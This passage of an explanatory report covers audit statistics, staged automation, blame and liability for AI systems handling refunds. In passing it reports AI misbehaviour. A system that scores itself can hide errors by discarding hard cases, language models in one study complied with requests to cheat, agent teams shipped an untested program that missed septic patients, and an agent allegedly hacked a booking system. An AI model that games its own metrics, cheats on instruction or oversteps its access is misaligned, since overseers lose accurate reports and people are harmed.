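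Whichever method the firm uses, neither the system nor its supplier should score the system's performance. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, points out that a system which measures its own error rate can lower that rate by discarding doubtful claims, without getting any better. A refund system could do the same by labelling its hardest cases "incomplete" and leaving them out of the total.

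### How many cases are enough

Even if an audit finds no errors, the system's error rate may be above zero, because the sample may have missed errors by chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3 ÷ n, so the result is called the rule of three.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
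| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 108 | About 2.8% |
| 250 | About 1.2% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 45,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |

A system that fails one time in ten could still produce thirty clean cases in a demonstration. If all 250 renewals that Utah requires for each group of medicines were correct, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

The British desk needs 108 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below its break-even point of 2.8%. A system with a true error rate of 2%, which is low enough to act alone, would pass this test only about one time in nine. The retailer should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows some errors. If it expects to find a rate of 2%, it needs more than 1,200 cases to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below the break-even point.

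These figures hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will handle later. Three hundred claims about one faulty kettle may provide little more information than one, because the system will probably treat them all alike. A correction for this kind of clustering overturned the planted-defect result in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. Cases may also change over time, so an audit from June is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the week after Christmas.

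### Rare and severe errors

When the worst errors are rare, the rule of three requires very large samples. Suppose the British system pays a fraudulent bulk claim for £50,000 once in 10,000 requests. If clerks catch 60% of such claims, review is worth its cost when the claims occur more often than once in 15,000 requests, so this error alone justifies review. But an audit of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no such claim. To show that the rate is below the break-even point, the retailer would need 45,000 clean cases, or all its requests for four and a half months. For a £5 million error, it would need 37 years of requests.

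*We Fixed the Scorer First* makes the useful point that a very harmful error calls for a stricter threshold, not a ban on the system acting alone, unless the harm is infinite. If one error is 10,000 times as harmful as another, a system that makes it one ten-thousandth as often has the same expected loss. This is right in principle, but a threshold so strict that nobody can test whether a system meets it has much the same effect as a ban.

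A firm usually does better to limit the loss. If the British system needs a clerk's approval to pay more than £500, no single payment made without approval can cost the retailer more than that. Even if every error cost £500, review would save more than it cost only if the error rate were above 0.67%, and 450 cases without an error would be enough to rule that out. The retailer also needs a daily limit on total payments, because a fault that paid £400 to each of 3,000 people in one night would stay under the single-payment limit.

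Payment limits don't help with some severe errors, such as sending one customer's bank details to another. To guard against these, the retailer can restrict what the system has access to. It can also hire people to try to make the system fail. If they succeed, the retailer learns something that 1,000 ordinary cases might not have shown. If they don't, that is reassuring, but the retailer can't calculate an error rate from it, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample of what customers send.

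### A fixed threshold or a policy that updates

So far, the manager has used the evidence to make a single decision, comparing the error rate with 2.8% to decide whether to raise the level of automation. But the system and the requests may change after she decides. An alternative is to keep revising the system's authority as results arrive.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulated investment decisions. An AI system and an established process each recommend a position, and the firm takes a weighted average of the two. The firm's policy sets the AI's weight, between 0 and 1. Dixon's updating policy revises its beliefs about market conditions as new evidence arrives. It gives the AI less weight when those beliefs are uncertain, when they have shifted sharply and when a mistake would be costly. It also accounts for how today's choice affects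 later ones.

Dixon tested the updating policy against five simpler ones. One gives the AI a constant weight, and another uses a threshold for the AI's reported confidence. The updating policy scored highest on Dixon's measure of governance quality when the AI was unreliable and changeable, when it was improving and when it was good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that quickly fell back towards the established process did slightly better.

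That ranking flatters the updating policy, because the measure rewards much the same things as the policy is designed to pursue. On investment returns adjusted for risk, it only tied with the confidence threshold for the best average rank. The average yearly returns from a separate set of 500 simulations per scenario give a better idea of what it offers:

| Quality of the AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Updating policy |
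| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy gives up nearly three percentage points a year when the AI is perfect, but it avoids most of the damage when the AI fails. In the failing scenario, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged about 35% with the AI alone and 12.5% under the policy. Whether the policy is worth using depends on how likely the AI is to fail, which the simulations can't establish.

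A refund desk can't average paying and refusing a claim, but it can change the share of cases that the system handles alone. It can also update its estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose the system makes 20 errors in a 1,000-case trial, a rate of 2%, and the retailer lets it act alone. Six months later, an audit of another 1,000 cases finds 35 errors. A firm that applied its threshold only once would not have run this audit. If the retailer weights the two samples equally, the combined rate is 2.75%, just inside the limit. If it gives the older cases half the weight because the system and the customers have changed since then, the rate is 3%, and review is worth its cost again.

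Azevedo's rough formula for how long to wait before rechecking quality divides the margin above the minimum acceptable quality by the rate at which quality is falling. If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it reaches a limit of 2.8% in about eight months. In his simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so the retailer should check again by the sixth month.

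A policy for updating the level of automation doesn't have to raise it automatically. *We Fixed the Scorer First* never lets a good error rate alone raise the level, because responsibility must end with a person or a recorded override. A retailer could restore the clerk's approval automatically after bad results, but after good results the system's owner could only propose removing it. This would delay raises when the system improves, but it would prevent a run of lucky audits alone from giving the system control of bank transfers.

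### Expanding in stages

Silent running leaves open how customers will react, and a full raise is an expensive way to find out. The British desk could proceed like this:

1. It runs the system silently on one class of requests and continues only if the upper bound on the error rate is below the break-even point.
2. It lets the system decide a random 500 requests a month alone, with a limit on each payment. Auditors decide the same requests again afterwards.
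3. It extends the system to half of that class and compares the results with the half that clerks still review.
4. It removes approval for the rest of the class, keeps auditing a random sample, and starts again at the first step for any new class.

Choosing the 500 requests at random prevents a manager who wants the trial to succeed from picking easy ones. The trial saves no money, since the audits cost as much as the reviews they replace. If the system's true error rate is 4%, its 12 extra errors a month will cost £1,440. The three-month total of £4,320 is about half of what a full raise would lose in one month. At that error rate, the auditors would expect to find about 60 errors in the 1,500 cases, compared with 42 at the break-even rate. The system would look good enough in only about one such trial in a hundred.

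### Lowering the level again

Before the retailer removes the clerk's approval, it should write down what would make it restore that step, while nobody yet has a success to defend. An audited error rate above 2.8% is an obvious trigger. Others could be a single payment above the limit or a new version of the supplier's model, which may make the old evidence irrelevant. Missing evidence should also be a trigger, because if the auditors fall two months behind, the retailer no longer knows whether the system is good enough.

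Raising the level of automation should require stronger evidence than bringing back review. Before a raise, the upper bound on the error rate should be below 2.8%. Review can return once the best estimate rises above 2.8%, because waiting for certainty would cost £8,800 a month if the true rate were 4%.

Restoring an approval button takes an afternoon, but the retailer also needs clerks to use it. The British desk's £20,000 a month pays for about seven. If the retailer has let them go, it may need three months to recruit and train replacements. At £5,000 per person, that costs £35,000, and the system's errors cost another £26,400 in the meantime. A raise that had been saving £5,000 a month would take more than a year to cover the total of £61,400. New clerks also lack the old ones' unwritten knowledge of what makes a photograph suspicious.

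Two clerks doing random audits would cost under £6,000 a month. They would supply the evidence the triggers depend on and would still know how to judge a claim.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. ITPro reported that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a working day, which seems a light load for a full-time employee. The union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It reversed the decision while the affected employees were still there, apologised, and let them choose between staying in their jobs,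 moving within the bank and taking redundancy.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and handling two-thirds of customer service chats, as Fortune reported at the time. Klarna expected a gain of $40 million. According to CX Dive, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month and resolved them in less than two minutes on average.

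In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. The company promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and it began recruiting people to work remotely and flexibly. By September, it had also reassigned people from marketing, engineering and legal teams to customer service, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025). The report was based on three employees' accounts, and Business Insider couldn't establish how many people had been moved. A company with enough trained agents wouldn't normally reassign engineers to customer service.

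In May 2025, Klarna still reported that response times had improved by 82% since the assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Neither figure measures how often the assistant was wrong. A fall in repeat issues may mean that the assistant solved more problems, or that some customers gave up. Klarna has published no error rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much quality fell or whether the new staff restored it.

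The reversal was also only partial. The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025, the same share as at the start, and Siemiatkowski denied that the company was turning away from AI, according to Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the equivalent work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, as GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reported. Klarna restored the customer's power to take a case away from the system. That override helps only customers who know something has gone wrong, because those who accept a wrong answer won't ask for a person.

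## How delegation changes blame and conduct

When customers discover that the refund system wrongly refused them, they will want to blame the manager who approved the higher level of automation, the clerk who was supposed to be watching, or the system itself. The manager and the clerk can guess beforehand how much they will be blamed. That guess may affect whether the manager delegates, what she tells the system to do, and how the clerk supervises it.

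### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating an unfair decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each. A decider could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. In some sessions she could instead pass the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse to decide. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

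When the decider chose the unfair split herself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from her. When she delegated and her delegate chose it, they took only 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating also earned her the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 17% when receivers could not punish to 56% when they could.

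Bartling and Fischbacher explain this with a simple measure of responsibility, in which each person's share depends on how much their action raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on what players did, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved, 40% after the decider delegated, and 100% after the delegate chose. By this measure, the delegate bore nearly all the responsibility. But about a quarter of the points that receivers deducted came from the decider, which was more than the decider's share of responsibility under this measure.

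Blame moved to the delegate, but the results were about as fair. When punishment was possible, 61% of groups ended with the fair split if deciders could delegate, and 63% if they couldn't. Unlike a refund system, the delegate also had points to lose, so the threat of punishment still worked on the person making the choice.

In another version of the experiment, which is closer to delegating to software, deciders could hand the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 when she chose that split herself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced her punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two-thirds.

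### Machines as delegates

Observers might treat an AI system like the delegate, because it evaluates a case and makes a decision, or like the die, because nobody can punish it. The evidence on people who delegate to machines is mixed.

*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) found that people were reluctant to give a machine a task that affected somebody else's money. Observers also judged those who delegated it rather harshly. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor people's trust in it explained the reaction. A manager who expected this reaction would have a reason to leave refunds with the clerk.

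The same two researchers and a colleague later found more leniency. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an experiment in which 149 participants solved picture puzzles, then each chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay.

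After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine ended up 44 euro cents better off than those who had relied on their own work. Delegating to a person brought a gain of only about 10 cents, which could be due to chance. The researchers tested each gain separately, and their published figures imply that the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that delegating to a machine can reduce the blame people receive than that it does so more than delegating to a person.

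The participants didn't exploit this leniency. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could again be due to chance. Participants who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate.

The two papers' findings may differ because observers in the later one knew the machine was as accurate as a person. If so, a manager who could show that her system made no more errors than the clerks would face less blame for a failure. Nobody has tested that in a workplace.

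### The employee beside the system

The refund desk also has a clerk, who did not choose the system and does not make all the decisions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 online participants were asked to imagine that a two-member bank team had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and the story did not indicate which member was at fault.

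Participants gave the person working with an AI system between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, than a person working with a human colleague. They did so even when they imagined being that person. This may be partly because people saw the AI system as less free to choose its actions, which accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect in one of the studies.

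These errors were imagined, and participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so they could not blame the executive who had put the team together. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) found that when real money was at stake, people felt no more or less responsible or guilty for a decision they shared with a machine than for one they shared with a person.

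The effect may also be too weak to change how people punish. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers held a selfish decision-maker slightly more responsible if she had followed an AI system's advice than if she had followed a person's, but did not punish her more.

How a firm describes its system may push blame the other way. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported on research in which staff tended to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. In the experiment, 1,261 managers reviewed documents containing planted errors. The documents were identical, except that the researchers attributed them to a person, an AI tool or an AI employee. Among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on the organisation chart, calling the AI an "employee" instead of a "tool" reduced the errors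 they caught by 16% and shifted accountability from them to the system. Managers at other firms showed little effect. The affected group was fewer than a quarter of the sample, but a retailer loses nothing by calling its system a tool.

People who would blame an AI system must blame someone else if they can't assign fault to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, for example by deleting a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company offering it and the AI itself. Each juror judged two cases, and 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

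One juror had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When reassigning the AI's share, the juror cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Giving the AI's whole share to the company would have raised the company's to 55%. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these jurors had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or user received more than a proportional share. Similarly, if a customer at the refund desk blames "the computer", others might blame her for sending a poor photograph.

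Which way blame shifts seems to depend on whom participants are allowed to blame and on how the firm describes the system. None of these studies let participants choose among everyone who could be blamed in the refund desk case, including the manager who removed the approval.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the clerk's predicament in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

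A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. To avoid false alarms, it had also programmed its system to wait a second before responding to an emergency. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked whether its drivers were paying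 attention.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' supervised probation. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and stopped testing elsewhere for about nine months. At the end of 2020 it sold its self-driving unit, which had been losing a lot of money.

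The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal punishment, although Uber had made the decisions about braking, software and crew. But she had some control over the outcome, since the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The stronger complaint against Uber is that it relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly, and didn't check whether she was doing it.

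In the laboratory, people blame even someone who has no real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, changed the delegation experiment so that the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. When deciders delegated, participants still punished them less and punished the delegates more. A clerk with an approval button and six seconds per claim is in a similar position, because customers see that she approved the decision but not how little time she had.

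A person who monitors an automated system may not know what standard people will apply to her. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments*, which covers three experiments with 1,811 participants, found that people judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimised harm, but used different criteria for people monitoring self-driving cars.

### Cheating through vague instructions

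Delegating a task can also change what a person is willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants for the numbers reported from ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

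| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

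A participant who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever she rolled a 2. With the dial, she could set profit as the goal and leave the machine to misreport the rolls. The shares were almost the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

The last figure probably overstates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so a participant who picked at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main results still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead, so vague goals seem to encourage cheating. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, so it is hard to know how people would behave with a bonus at stake.

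When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They didn't ask machines for significantly more cheating than people in the die task, and asked them for only slightly more in a similar task about tax. When told to cheat fully, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

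If a manager tells her clerks to turn down valid refund claims, some of them will object, and one may tell head office. When she raises the level of automation so that claims no longer need a clerk's approval, she also removes the people who might have refused. She may never even have to give such an order. Giving the system a target of keeping refunds below $50,000 a month could have the same effect, and she could truthfully deny having asked for valid claims to be turned down. The retailer can make this harder by requiring written rules for refusing a claim, in words it would be willing to show a customer.

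Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether delegation makes people more selfish. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let people involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 with a stranger, though this took extra time. Those who thought an AI system could take on moral responsibility used ChatGPT, kept more for themselves and felt less bad about doing so. By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people became more cooperative when they delegated, in a game where a group must contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. The results may differ because cooperation in that game also protects the person who delegates. A review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still lists the effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation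 as an open question.

### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

When a firm divides one job among several AI agents, a problem can arise that none of them deals with. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements on the data provided. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model.

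The teams' programs missed more septic patients to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they caught about 16 fewer of the 28 septic patients in the test than the single agent's programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the patients it missed, or to try to fix it. Across the models, these three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

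Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, nor did telling coders to take concerns to the project manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, helped a good deal on three of the five models but unevenly on the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

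The researchers tested only Anthropic's models. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap less well, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. The results don't show that agents respond to blame, since nobody threatened to blame them. The safety lead was told to check the whole program and had the authority to change it.

One agent on the refund desk might read claims, another check orders and a third make payments. Even if each did its part correctly, the desk could still refuse every claim from one postal district. The retailer could instruct one agent to test the combined result and let it stop the others, but a person would still need to answer for that agent.

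### Who will push for a raise, and who will resist it

A manager who can shift blame to a system has a reason to delegate too readily. Suppose raising the level of automation would earn her a $1,000 bonus but has a 60% chance of failing in a way that would cost her $2,000 if she took all the blame. Her expected loss is $1,200, more than the bonus, so she leaves the clerk in charge. If a third of the blame fell on the system, roughly the share that fell on the die, her expected loss would drop to about $800 and she would approve the change, even though the system would be no safer for customers.

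The evidence that people delegate to avoid blame is strong when the delegate is a person, at least in the laboratory, where people delegated more than three times as often when punishment was possible. The evidence is much weaker for machines. Participants in the study by Feier and colleagues didn't delegate significantly more to a machine than to a person. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when vague instructions gave them a better excuse, but about half delegated whatever the type of instruction. Their results support a different worry, that people ask for worse conduct once they are delegating. People may also learn to use delegation as an excuse. When Bartling and Fischbacher repeated their game for ten rounds, with people as delegates, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

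The clerk has the opposite problem, which can make her too strict or too lenient. Suppose she would lose 10 points of reputation for blocking a good payment against the system's advice, but only 2 for approving a bad one that it recommended. She protects her reputation best by approving every payment unless she is more than 83% sure it is bad. If the penalties were reversed, she would block any payment she thought had more than a 17% chance of being bad. A retailer that considers the two errors equally serious would want her to block a payment when that chance is above 50%.

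None of these experiments measured how a supervisor's overrides change when she expects blame, so this second prediction rests mostly on reasoning. Its first step, that people change their conduct to avoid punishment, has some support. When deciders couldn't delegate, the threat of punishment raised the share who chose the fair split from 35% to 63%. But unlike the clerk, those deciders fully controlled the result.

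A claims clerk may not resist every increase in automation. An increase that leaves her approving claims she has no time to read exposes her to blame, while removing her from the process may protect her, if she keeps her job. Clerks who fear blame might therefore prefer full automation to a nominal right of approval, and a manager could mistake that preference for trust in the system.

When the retailer plants false claims, it could test for defensive approval by asking the clerk, before she decides each claim, how likely the payment is to be wrong. If she keeps approving payments that she rates as probably wrong, she can spot the errors but doesn't think it is safe to stop them.

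## Who answers for the outcome

A clerk who doesn't feel safe stopping a doubtful payment is guessing how other people will blame her. Courts and regulators instead apply legal rules. Most hold the organisation liable and some hold individual managers liable, but hardly any allow the defence that the system made the decision by itself.

### The organisation

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The same answer linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for a refund, which the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered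 the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one page against another.

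The chatbot could only give advice, and the airline's employees made the decision to refuse the refund. A firm can therefore become liable for a system before it lets the system act. But the tribunal awarded damages because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company with good test records might do better, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts.

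In 2026, a German beauty-treatment company tried more elaborate defences before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm and lost. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot composed its answers autonomously and that nobody could trace why it gave them. It also argued that a contractor had built the chatbot using accurate texts, and that customers know chatbots make mistakes.

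The court rejected all of this. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this easy fix as proof that the company had enough control all along. The court also held the company responsible for its contractor. The order is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors themselves as liable. The order affects them personally only if the company culpably repeats the false claims. A court could then fine the company up to €250,000 or detain its directors for up to six months. The company may appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

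Later that month a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the operator couldn't rely on the legal protection for ordinary search results.

These rulings concern what systems told people, and courts have said much less about actions taken by agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The person who lost her place might blame the user, the company that deployed the agent, the maker of the model or the cloud provider.

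The most prominent ruling on an agent's actions so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon's website when a user tells it to. Amazon had forbidden this and sued under the federal anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access to a computer. The court found that Amazon would probably lose, reasoning that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who gains access.

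Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built the product. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. A different design might have made Perplexity responsible for the same purchase. The judges acknowledged that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

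If a retailer runs an agent on its own refund desk, calling the agent a tool doesn't help the retailer, because the retailer is the one using it. Under a 2025 law, AB 316, California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from making the opposite argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

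English law reaches a similar result through old principles. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, set out its view of liability for AI harms. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the group considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. It also expects liability to depend heavily on how closely people supervised the system, or should have.

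Replacing a careless clerk with a faulty system could make some customers' claims harder to win. An employer is liable for a clerk's negligence at work even if the employer itself took every care. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* points out that this rule, vicarious liability, generally can't extend to an AI tool, because the tool itself can't be liable. The customer then needs a contract, a statute or proof that some person or company was careless. Ordinary refunds aren't affected, since the retailer owes the money under the contract of sale whether a clerk or a system refused it.

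Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A retailer would then be responsible for its system's mistakes much as it is for its clerks' mistakes.

### Senior managers

A company pays damages with its owners' money, and the manager who approved the raise may still collect her bonus. British financial regulators have had a way to reach her since 2016. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as a response to the problems that emerged in the financial crisis. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, supervises how financial firms treat customers.)

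Each firm divides its important responsibilities among named senior managers, whom the regulators must approve, and writes down who is responsible for what. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if it shows that she failed to take the steps a reasonable person in her position would have taken to prevent the breach.

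A manager can be held personally responsible for the decision to rely on a supplier, as a case without AI shows. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by its main IT supplier, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he hadn't made sure the bank had enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

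The regulators have kept the same regime for AI. The FCA confirmed in evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules, including this one, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. David Geale of the FCA said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to the committee's report, as quoted by the software supplier Aveni.

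In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to clarify what accountability requires of senior managers. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review's five levels of autonomy, which have the same names as those on Feng and colleagues' scale. The review finds that the regime works well at the first three levels but expects trouble at the top two, approver and observer. An opaque model's behaviour can drift after approval, which makes it harder to say which manager was really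 in charge of a result, or to show that she took reasonable steps. The review suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing, but doesn't recommend a new senior role for AI.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) presents the guidance as help in applying the existing rules. A month later, Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

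Managers can work out some of this for themselves. Two lenders might each let a system handle complaints alone. One manager has a random audit, a limit on each payment, a monthly check and a written rule for bringing people back to handle complaints, while the other has a supplier's brochure and a sentence in a policy saying that a human remains in the loop. Kirk and colleagues advise that such a sentence is unlikely to satisfy the regime. A firm should record what that person is supposed to do, when they can step in and whom they tell.

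The regime makes the person who approves a higher level of automation bear the consequences, which fits the separation of proposing from approving that Fama and Jensen recommended. Its weakness is that a manager can protect herself by producing documents as well as by making systems safer, and managers will produce more documents if the regulator accepts them as proof of reasonable steps. The retailer isn't a financial firm, so it has no such regime and must create the consequences itself, for example by taking audited errors into account when it sets the business owner's bonus.

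### Supervising staff

The person whose job is to catch the system's mistakes works below the managers. It is fair to make her answer for a missed error only if she had the time to look for it, the knowledge to recognise it and the power to stop it.

Whether the approver had enough time is the easiest thing to test. A clerk who works 160 hours a month and must approve all 10,000 refund requests alone has about 58 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do only 2,400. Her employer knew when it drew up the rota that the other 7,600 customers would be relying on checks that nobody would make.

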